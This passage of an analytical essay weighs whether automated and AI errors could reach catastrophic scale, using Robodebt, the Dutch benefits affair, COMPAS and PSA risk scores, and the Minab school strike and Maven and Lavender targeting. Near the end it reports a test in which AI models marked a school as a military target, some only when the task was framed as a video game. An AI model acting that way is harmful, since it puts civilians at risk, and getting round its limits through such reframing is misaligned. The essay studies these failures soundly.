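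The reply is that Robodebt shows what automated error does at scale, whether or not the program uses AI. The software applied one bad inference to an entire caseload, and the agency left each recipient to disprove it. An agency could do the same with a neural network. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* applies that term to everything from fixed formulas to modern AI, and the Royal Commission's recommendations cover automation in general. The Dutch case also supports this view, because the tax authority's software was more advanced than the Australian agency's but caused a smaller share of the harm.

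This reply has limits, because Robodebt doesn't show how often an AI system would make such a mistake, and a good one might well have detected that casual workers have uneven incomes. Robodebt's error was also unusually easy to diagnose. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies publish their "business rules and algorithms" so that independent experts can examine them. An expert would have needed only a single page to examine the averaging method, whereas publishing the billions of numbers inside a language model would help far less.

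The British Home Office has tested a language model on decisions with higher stakes. The tool summarizes the transcript of an asylum interview for the official who decides the claim. In its own evaluation, published in April 2025, the Home Office estimated that the tool saved 23 minutes a case, but found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The evaluators removed those summaries from the trial.

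An official can still read the transcript, so a flawed summary need not lead to a wrongful refusal. But the tool saves time largely because officials read less of the transcript, so those who rely on it most are the least likely to notice that it has left out an episode of torture. Officials working unaided also miss things, and the 9% would be more informative if it could be compared with an error rate for their own notes. The errors would also differ from those of Robodebt. A summariser might leave out one thing in one file and garble another in the next, so no single test case would expose them all. A refund could not remedy the worst outcome, which is sending someone back to be killed.

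### Paying the money back

Robodebt mostly took money, which a state can return. Total redress comes to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. That includes A$1.76 billion in debts the government has cancelled or refunded, a A$112 million settlement from 2021 and a further A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of payments for people who want an individual assessment, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

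The Netherlands has paid far more per victim than Australia but has found repair harder. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. According to the Tweede Kamer answers, total spending had reached €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, out of a budget of €11.3 billion. The redress agency also made many mistakes of its own, despite knowing it was under national scrutiny. The same answers show that its quick first check failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom it later accepted as victims, about a third of the eventual total, and that it missed 14,083 of the 17,937 deadlines courts had set for its decisions.

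By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had also claimed for further losses, such as a house or a job, and the government had settled 3,300 of those claims. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a government announcement, says that one committee would have needed another 15 years to clear its queue of 9,000, so officials are steering those parents to faster routes. In questions published by the Tweede Kamer, members of parliament asked why one route paid an average of €72,937 and another about €26,000.

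Palmen, whose advice the authority ignored in 2017, is now the state secretary in charge of redress. She has warned that the government will miss its end-of-2027 target unless the foundation that most claimants choose raises its pace from about 300 cases a month to 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*.

The cost to the Dutch State may grow. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the three children of the mother whose wages it had seized. A week later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). The judges treated the family as an exceptional case, so other children's claims won't automatically succeed.

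### Did the errors weaken the state?

If such errors could contribute to a catastrophe, they would most likely do so by making people unwilling to trust or use public institutions. *Accountability and justice* concludes that Robodebt made many people less willing to engage with government services and trust them. This is very plausible for people who received a false debt, but it doesn't show how far trust fell across the country.

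National surveys also can't settle whether these errors weakened the state. In both countries trust in government jumped in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, although Robodebt had just collapsed and the Dutch affair was in the news. It then fell back. By 2022 Dutch trust in parliament was well below its pre-pandemic level. The affair may have contributed, but so may lockdowns, a bitter dispute with farmers and very long coalition talks. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to follow people who received false debts alongside similar people who did not, and check whether the first group stopped claiming benefits they were entitled to. Without such a comparison, it is reasonable to suspect that the errors weakened the state, but the size of any effect remains unmeasured.

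The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021, in the middle of the pandemic. The resignation did damage, because it left the country with a caretaker cabinet for almost a year, but it was also a correction. Ministers accepted responsibility for what parliament had exposed, and voters could judge them at an election two months later. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again and he returned to office, so the political consequences were smaller than the resignation suggested. The caretaker government kept running the pandemic response, but not smoothly. The curfew it introduced eight days after resigning led to several nights of riots. In February a court in The Hague ordered the government to lift the curfew, but an appeal court suspended that order. It is unknown whether the benefits affair added to the unrest.

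Australia corrected the scheme through the courts and then an election, after which the new government set up the Royal Commission. Peter Gordon, a lawyer for the victims, called the settlement proof that Australia is a nation "ruled by laws and not by kings". Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, welcomed the money but said that nobody had held the scheme's designers to account. Both seem right, because the courts made the state repay people, but officials who consider hiding a legal warning in future have seen that the penalty for doing so was mild.

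On the five tests, both cases are severe harms well short of a global catastrophe. Each was confined to one area of one country's administration, and the rest of the state still worked well enough to pay for redress. The Dutch redress budget is about 1% of a year's national output. The damage was limited mainly because somebody outside the agency could force it to stop. In the Netherlands this safeguard failed for years because the highest administrative court agreed with the agency. A poorer state, or one whose judges answered to the government, might never have cancelled the debts.

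## Risk scores in American criminal courts

A court cannot give back time in jail the way a government can refund a wrongful debt. Soon after most arrests in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in custody, and many judges see a risk score when making that decision. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to commit another offence or miss a court date. Statisticians build one by searching the records of past defendants for features associated with re-arrest, such as youth or earlier convictions, and giving each feature a weight. Judges consult pretrial scores when deciding on release and sentencing scores when deciding the punishment after a conviction. Most of these tools are far simpler than modern AI.

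The best-known score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), from Northpointe, since renamed Equivant. According to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, it draws on 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe designed the recidivism score to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. It runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The labels don't correspond to fixed probabilities of reoffending. In the Florida data that ProPublica studied, 61.2% of men with a "high" score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women.

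Dozens of jurisdictions use a simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which takes the defendant's age and a short list of facts about criminal history. It rates from 1 to 6 the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a printout of the scores, the criminal history behind them, and a recommendation that the judge could accept, modify or ignore.

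### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 from the pretrial stage. Its reporters matched names and birth dates to court records and looked for new arrests. Their main comparison covers 7,214 defendants and treats "medium" and "high" scores alike as predictions that the person would reoffend. The figures come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

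| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate (non-reoffenders with a medium or high score) | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate (reoffenders with a low score) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a COMPAS score that labeled them a risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

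Northpointe rejected the conclusion and pointed to the last row of the table. About six in ten of the people COMPAS flagged in each group went on to reoffend, so a judge could read a flag the same way for everyone. Other researchers, Flores and colleagues, replied that each score from 1 to 10 also carried about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017) reanalyzed the data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and found that both replies were approximately correct. She also found that the gap in error rates that ProPublica reported was real and persisted at the stricter cutoff some critics preferred.

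ProPublica did make one mistake, which was to keep some reoffenders whose scores were too recent for a full two-year follow-up while dropping comparable people who had not reoffended. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this, and the overall reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false-positive rate hardly changes, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend. But the correction makes COMPAS look less reliable. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, the share of flagged people who reoffended drops from 61% to about 52%.

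"Reoffending" here means a new arrest, so if police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the difference between the groups comes from where the police were. A false positive in this data is a wrong score, and ProPublica's comparison doesn't show how many of these scores led to someone being jailed.

### Why the gap cannot be tuned away

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica and Northpointe could both have their numbers right, because the numbers constrain each other. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the false-negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders the score misses. The false-positive rate, FPR, is then:

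FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

An example with two groups of 1,000 people shows this. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35. It flags 65% of the reoffenders, or 325 people. Since they make up 60% of everyone flagged, the score must also flag about 217 people who don't reoffend, or 43% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the second group, only 400 people reoffend. With the same PPV and FNR, the score flags 260 reoffenders and about 173 non-reoffenders, who are 29% of the 600 non-reoffenders.

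So even if a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the score catches the same share of reoffenders in each, it can still wrongly flag 43% of the people who would not reoffend in one group and 29% in the other. Raising the cutoff for the first group until the false-positive rates matched would make the score miss more of that group's reoffenders, and flagged people would then reoffend at different rates in the two groups. As long as the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, only a score that predicts perfectly can be equal on all three measures.

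However, better prediction would reduce errors for both groups and narrow the gap between them. In the same example, a positive predictive value of 0.9 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 would give false-positive rates of 10% and about 7%. It is unclear how much prediction can improve, because reoffending depends partly on things that happen after the questionnaire, such as losing a job. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, COMPAS ranked their risk correctly 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

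Someone has to choose the cutoff for an imperfect risk score. A lower cutoff misses fewer reoffenders but flags more harmless people. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. A court that accepted the upper figure would knowingly jail many harmless people.

### Would judges do better alone?

Judges without a risk score still make the same predictions, but no one publishes their false-positive rates. If they predict worse than a model does, refusing to use the model also sends people to jail unnecessarily. The best-known evidence for this human-baseline argument comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018).

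Researchers trained a model on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information the judges had at the bail hearing. The model combined many small decision trees, each of which sorts defendants by a few yes-or-no questions. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court, so the main outcome the model predicted was missed court dates.

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, which makes it difficult to compare a model's decisions fairly with those of judges. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around it because some judges are more lenient than others, and chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour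 is on record, and have the model pick ten of them to jail. That leaves 80 released defendants in each group, and the researchers can compare how many missed court.

Kleinberg and colleagues' largest estimates also assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the model could cut failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures, while also reducing racial disparities. They found similar results in a national dataset, and suggest that judges err by treating noise as signal.

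Other research also suggests that the human baseline is poor. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Oden Oren and Chad Topaz studied nearly 70,000 of the city's arraignments and found that judges with a law-enforcement background were 3.9% more likely to order detention, according to Davis Vanguard's *Research Finds Judges’ Professional Backgrounds Linked to Higher Bail and Detention Decisions* (2026).

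The argument has a large gap because it relies on a simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that courts would follow their model, but real judges are free not to. Some decisions that look like bad predictions may reflect a judge's other aims, such as protecting a particular victim or keeping a parent at home. The model was also custom-built, so its gains don't carry over to whatever score a county has bought.

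### What happened when judges received scores

The Dane County trial came close to a direct test. Clerks gave the judge the PSA printout when the case number ended in an even digit and withheld it otherwise. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the printout and 69.9% without it. But the judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way and made no fewer mistakes with the printout. A mistake meant setting bail for someone who would have behaved or releasing someone who didn't.

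Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The same was true of Llama 3, an open language model that they prompted to act as a Dane County judge. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and newer models are much more capable, so its result is weak evidence of how they would do. The PSA result does not flatly contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, because a local formula turns the PSA's scores into a recommendation based partly on how much risk the county will tolerate. Harsh recommendations may therefore be due to the county's caution as much as to bad prediction.

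A randomised trial in Utah had different results. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from four counties where a judge makes the first decision from paper files, with no hearing and no defence lawyer. The judges were harsher than the PSA. They released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and 23.6% when they had one. Whether that is an improvement depends on one's values, and the evidence favours showing judges the score if one thinks cash bail itself does a lot of harm.

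Imai and colleagues also object, more basically, that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but a judge needs to know whether bail would change that. Some people would behave well or reoffend regardless of bail, while for others cash bail makes a new offence more likely. Two defendants with the same score may therefore call for opposite decisions.

The most encouraging field result comes from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in 2014. The research organisation MDRC studied more than 60,000 cases and found less use of money bail and more releases, with no rise in new crime or missed court dates, according to Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release*. Arnold Ventures is the foundation that funded the PSA. The county changed other policies and trained its judges at the same time, so the PSA may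 explain only part of the change. Elsewhere, judges often ignore the recommendations, and RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* concludes that the tools have had little effect on bail and detention.

### Total error, or error the machine adds

Suppose judges working alone needlessly jail 100 of every 1,000 defendants, and judges who see a risk score needlessly jail 80. The score reduces the total but could still harm some defendants. Perhaps 50 of the original 100 now go home, and 30 other people go to jail who would have gone home if the judge had never seen the score.

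A legislature choosing whether to adopt a score should look mainly at total error across all 1,000 defendants, while a court deciding who deserves a remedy has to consider the 30. The claim that AI errors could become catastrophic depends on how much error the score adds, because society has long lived with the mistakes judges make unaided. So far the score seems to have added roughly no net error in Dane County, and in Utah it may have prevented more needless bail than it caused. However, this comparison does not account for the fact that judges tend to err in different ways, while courts that share a score can all err in the same way.

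### Finding a wrong score and undoing it

Some scores are wrong because an input is wrong, such as a conviction that belongs to another person with the same name. Such mismatches happen easily; when ProPublica checked a sample of its own matches between scores and criminal records, 3.75% were wrong. The PSA printout lists the inputs and the events behind them, so a defence lawyer has a fair chance of spotting the error. This is harder with COMPAS because Northpointe keeps the exact calculations secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court still allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided the scores didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings.

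If the inputs are correct but the prediction is wrong, the mistake may never be discovered. People hear about it when a judge releases someone who then commits a robbery, but nothing reveals the mistake when a judge jails someone who would have gone back to work and committed no crime. A Robodebt victim could at least look for old payslips, but a defendant in jail can't produce evidence of what he would have done at home. Officials who hear only about mistaken releases will tend to become harsher, and they may adjust their scores to be harsher too.

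In practice the defendant asks for lower bail or challenges the detention on legal grounds, which can take years even when no software is involved. In January 2021 Gerald Kowalczyk, who was homeless, was arrested after trying to buy food with a credit card he had found. A judge set bail at $75,000. Kowalczyk spent six months in jail and then pleaded guilty, according to Davis Vanguard's *California Supreme Court Decision Strengthens Case against Money Bail, Advocates Say* (2026). In April 2026, more than five years after the arrest, the California Supreme Court held that his detention had been unconstitutional.

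A ruling like that can free people who are still in jail, but it can't give them back the six months, or any job or home they lost in the meantime. A guilty plea is especially hard to undo. A defendant who can go home sooner by pleading guilty has a reason to do it even if he is innocent, and the conviction then raises his risk score the next time police arrest him.

### Why this falls short of catastrophe

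American jails held roughly 750,000 people in the mid-2010s. If faulty scores had wrongly put all of them there, it would have been among the worst injustices in the country's modern history. But that number is less than a tenth of the ten million deaths in Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold, and nearly all of those jailed would have lived. The harm also spreads slowly, because states and counties run their own courts under their own laws. A faulty score used in Florida can jail people in Oregon only if Oregon adopts it too.

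Legislatures can reverse a policy, and doing so can have a larger effect than any measured for a risk score. After New York restricted bail in 2020, judges detained defendants in nearly 75,000 fewer cases over five years than they would have under 2019 practice, according to Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York’s Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026). The correction was incomplete because the median cash bail for a misdemeanour rose from $500 to $2,500 over roughly the same period.

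Someone who takes the catastrophic claim seriously could accept all of this and still worry about courts, because courts also correct other institutions' errors. Robodebt's averaging ended when the government conceded a court case. Suppose judges came to approve risk scores as routinely as busy caseworkers approve flagged files, and appeal courts checked only whether the judge had followed the right procedure. Detention would still hide the false positives, so the records would contain little evidence of error. The state would then have trouble noticing its mistakes in welfare and policing too, so the number of people in jail would no longer be a good measure of the danger.

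There is little sign yet that judges have stopped overruling risk scores. In Dane County, the judge rejected the PSA's recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where the judge had seen it. Defenders of the courts should worry more about how slowly courts correct themselves even when no algorithm is involved. California's Supreme Court had already told judges in 2021 to consider whether a defendant could afford bail, and "they ignored it", says Sujung Kim of the San Francisco Public Defender's Office in Davis Vanguard's *SF Public Defender Interns Launch Court Watch Study to Monitor Compliance* (2026). Kim's office represents defendants, so her account is partisan. The office now sends interns to court to record whether judges follow the 2026 ruling. A similar count of how often judges overrule risk scores would give early warning if they stopped doing so.

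## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American planners were using the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from Palantir, to identify and rank targets. Critics blamed AI within days. The Pentagon still hasn't published its inquiry, and former officials, people close to the inquiry and Palantir disagree about how much the software had to do with the deaths.

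### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American intelligence had classified the site as military. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall appeared between the school and the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Guards' naval base was still less than 100 yards away, but the school now had its own entrance, a playground and sports markings visible from above.

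In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation of that database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on staff typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Officials reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody changed its entry.

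The New York Times reported that the military's imagery of the site was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, roughly three years after the wall was built. The imagery's age therefore can't fully explain why reviewers mistook the school for part of the base.

The final checks were rushed, according to The New Indian Express's summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg report, which drew on officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry. Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all took part in the reviews, and confidence that the Minab site was military stayed high throughout. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people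 to one, and nobody from the team examined the site. American forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

If five kinds of reviewer each checked targets independently, and each missed one mistaken target in five, all five would miss the same mistake only once in 3,125 cases. But if they all start from the same database entry and see nothing that contradicts it, the later reviews add very little, and the chance of a miss stays close to one in five. The test of dependence applies to people too, and the Minab reviews seem to have failed it.

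Reported death tolls differ. The Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* (Știrile ProTV) cites Amnesty International's figure of 156 dead, including 120 children, which is based on Iranian data that nobody could verify independently. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths, including more than 100 children under 12. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports over 170, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports at least 175.

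### What Maven contributed

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting forces, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. It gathers satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports in one program. Planners can click on a possible target, compare it with others, and get suggestions about which munition to use and how much fuel the mission needs. Work that used to take hours or days now takes minutes. Large language models in the system, such as Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

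In March, former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people had made the fatal mistake. The compound was probably a "deliberate" target, meaning planners had selected it in advance from a list the military had compiled over decades. The officials said the military would have taken it off the list if anyone had identified the school. Reviewers would have looked at the site again in the day or two before the strike, and would normally have sent anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new images. But a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to think anything looked odd.

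Bloomberg's September account gives AI a larger role. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Bloomberg listed "flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI" among the causes. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven when selecting targets, and some military personnel expected it to identify inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

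Palantir and Bloomberg's sources could both be right, because software can do everything its makers promised while its users rely on it for a check it never performs. That would still be an error, and an unusual kind of automation bias, in which reviewers took the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound.

Sources agree less about the role of the language models. The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot of this kind apparently played no decisive role in selecting the school. Both claims could be true if the model mostly ranked sites that people had listed years before. Nobody has published the records that would show whether it did.

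The evidence is fairly strong that the United States fired the missile, that its information about the site was out of date, and that people approved the attack. No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school on its own. It's much harder to know whether planners would have hit the school without Maven. They might have, because the site was probably already on the target list. But without such fast software they might not have been able to prepare 1,000 targets in a few days, and a shorter list could have left out Minab or given someone time to check it properly.

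Outdated records contributed to deaths before the military had AI targeting software. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. They meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that July that his agency had used a faulty method to locate the office, and that databases meant to prevent such mistakes still lacked the embassy's new address. People therefore made errors much like the one at Minab without AI. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, however, outdated records could have affected more than 1,000 strikes.

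Correction has been slow. Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster and so not a neutral source, reported in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) that officials in the inquiry said the Americans knew within hours that they were responsible. But President Trump at first tried to blame Iran. The formal investigation began in March, and by July the Pentagon had released no results and had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. In mid-November the Pentagon still said its investigation was under way. That month the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, began publishing their own analysis of whether the attack broke the laws of war.

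Families in Minab have no obvious equivalent of the tribunals and courts that Robodebt's victims could turn to. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* objects that even grave civilian harm doesn't oblige the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit, or account for itself publicly.

### Could a better system have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. People overlooked the changes in the satellite images and missed public information about the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. Software can read far more than a team of analysts. Some targeting experts in the Los Angeles Times investigation propose automatically checking each target against a public service such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Bloomberg reports that Palantir has since added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence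 behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it.

A check like that could plausibly have saved the children of Minab. The case for it rests on a comparison with people, who approved a school as a military target after several reviews. Fatigue also wouldn't make an automatic search less reliable after the first 900 targets.

In a November 2026 test, Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, showed current models public satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, in which the wall is visible, and asked them to mark military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that models from eight companies took part. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%), more often than any other model. OpenAI's models never marked it in the ordinary test, but three of them did in 28%, 34% and 41% of trials when Vals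 presented the task as a video game. In response, Anthropic said that such uses broke its rules and that today's systems aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

The Vals test doesn't show what happened in February, and it was harsh in some ways. The researchers asked for targets, sometimes exactly three, in a picture that included a real military base. They counted a hit whenever a model's box covered the school building, so a loosely drawn box around the base might have counted too. OpenAI's zero is also hard to interpret, because a model can score zero either by recognising the school or by declining to choose any targets. The test also didn't measure the search of maps and listings that the targeting experts want, and an ordinary database lookup might well do that better than the most capable image model. But the results are evidence against the assumption that a newer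 model, shown a newer picture, would have noticed the school without being told to look for one.

The harder problem is getting people to act on a warning. An analyst had already seen the changes in 2019, but the information led to no action. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the US military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm and lacks only the institutional commitment to use them. A better system helps only if somebody has the time to review a doubtful target and the authority to remove it. In a hypothetical case, an automatic check flags 100 of 1,000 targets as doubtful, and one specialist has three twelve-hour days to examine them. She has less than 22 minutes for each, with commanders waiting for the list.

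### What happened after Maven reached Somalia

If AI made targeting more accurate, civilian deaths per strike should fall after a military adopts it, other things equal. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, tried to find out whether they did. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, published jointly with The Intercept in November, looked at alleged American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived at an airbase there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

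| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

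The data cannot show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it did. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians in the earlier period is also based on only about nine incidents, so chance could explain much of the apparent rise.

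Later figures suggest that policy mattered a great deal. According to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, the United States carried out 219 attacks in Somalia in Trump's first term but only 51 in President Biden's four years, although the Pentagon kept Project Maven going. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a separate investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

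Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that the campaign has killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, while the American military has confirmed five deaths. If a military doesn't accept that a death happened, it has no reason to investigate whether its software contributed.

Shabibi describes one strike in which AI did have a known part. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. He said that they were farm workers on their way home, but the American military rejected his claim. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and this made possible the fatal mistake of treating the people in it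 as fighters.

### Lavender in Gaza

Outdated records were the problem at Minab, but a system can also add people who were on no earlier list. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that a check of a sample had found about 10% of the names to be wrong, and that the army approved the system for wide use anyway. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

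The army denied this account. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. Nobody outside the army has been able to determine which account is correct.

If the officers were right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though being marked did not necessarily mean being bombed. At 20 seconds a name, one person could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, which leaves little room for judgement. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress more generally that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

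But not all the deaths in Abraham's account would count as errors. His sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it killed. Those deaths would be the result of a policy, which a perfectly accurate system would not have changed. The 10% error rate is a borderline case, because nobody intended any particular mistake but commanders allegedly knew about the rate and accepted it.

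A treaty on autonomous weapons might not help here. Governments met at the United Nations in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating one. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition used there covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so it would exclude Maven and, by the same reasoning, Lavender.

### How far simple addition goes

At a hundred wrongful deaths a day, a global catastrophe of ten million deaths would still be about 274 years away. To use invented figures, a military would cause that daily toll if it struck 1,000 targets a day, 1% of them were wrong, and each error killed ten people. The answer changes a good deal with less favourable assumptions:

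| Targets a day | Share wrong | Deaths per error | Deaths a day | Years to reach ten million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 100 | 274 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 170 | 1,700 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 10 | 10,000 | 2.7 |

Even if every error were as deadly as the one at Minab, as the third row assumes, the attacks would have to continue at the pace of the Iran war's first day for 16 years. Real campaigns run out of targets, missiles or political support much sooner. The rates in the first row, applied to the 13,500 strikes in Iran, give 1,350 deaths. The last row describes something close to a world war, in which strikes on wrong targets would cause only some of the deaths. If a commander continued for almost three years with one target in ten wrong, those strikes would also no longer be errors in the ordinary sense.

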